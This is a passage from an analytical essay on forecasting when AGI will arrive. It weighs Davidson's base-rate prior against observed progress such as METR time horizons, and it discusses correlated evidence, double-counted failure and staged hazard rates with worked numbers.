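The median expert's 40% chance by 2050 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 10 for someone who starts with a first-trial probability of 1/300. Whether that ratio is reasonable depends on how often a field would make this much progress and still be decades from its goal. Nobody has a good record of such cases, so the ratio is as much a matter of judgment as the first-trial probability.

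The choice of prior within Davidson's preferred range changes the forecast about sixfold. Judging by the table, observed progress should therefore matter more than that choice if its likelihood ratio is well above six or well below one-sixth. Much weaker evidence outweighs the Lindy question of whether the hazard rate has fallen with each failure or stayed constant. With a likelihood ratio of 10 and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast is 21% if the rate has fallen and 25% if it has stayed constant.

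The evidence deserves more weight if it measures something that AGI requires and if similar trends have predicted well before. For example, Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication succeeded, which Albright attributed to visible trends. A benchmark that omits judgment and long projects deserves less weight, even if its scores rise smoothly. If a forecaster knew how much work remained and how fast researchers were completing it, the number of years since 1956 would add nothing to the forecast. Davidson points out that such knowledge could also justify a forecast well below the prior.

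Some forecasters rely mainly on observed progress. The AI Futures Project's original model used METR's time horizons to predict when an AI system would become so useful for coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a revision that also considers revenue and how much AI speeds up research. The forecast dates moved slightly earlier.

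However, these kinds of evidence overlap, because better models improve all of them at once. Three independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise a 2.6% prior to 42%. If all three reflected the same improvement in the same models, they would raise it only to about 7.5%. A forecast can also count past failure twice. Davidson chose the first-trial probability in 2021, knowing that nobody had built AGI. If that knowledge led him to choose a lower probability, reducing it again for the same years of failure makes the forecast too low.

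### A starting point, or no information?

The best argument for using the prior is that every forecast needs one. A likelihood ratio only updates an existing probability, so a forecaster who ignores base rates still starts from some estimate, probably without examining it. Davidson's framework makes that estimate explicit so others can challenge it.

Critics of the constant-chance assumption point to the electric light bulb. No number of inventors in ancient Greece could have made one. By the early nineteenth century, Humphry Davy could produce electric light, but not cheaply or for long. By Edison's time, inventors had made many working bulbs, and a practical one was probably only a matter of time. On this view, averaging over all the years of trying gives an estimated chance of success that was wrong at every stage. Defenders reply that Edison tested thousands of materials, any of which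 might have worked, so the search resembled a series of random draws. But this describes only the last stage, and the disagreement about AGI is largely over whether AI research has reached that stage.

Elapsed time alone can't show whether AI research is in its last stage, but it helps once a forecaster has some idea of the stage. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI research is in its last stage, and that the hazard rate is 10% per year in that stage and 0.1% otherwise. The chance of AGI within ten years is then about 7%. If tests of open-ended work raised the chance of being in the last stage to 50%, the forecast would rise to 33%. Ten more years without AGI would lower the chance of being in the last stage from 50% to about 26%, a much larger change than any ten years of failure in the twentieth century could justify.
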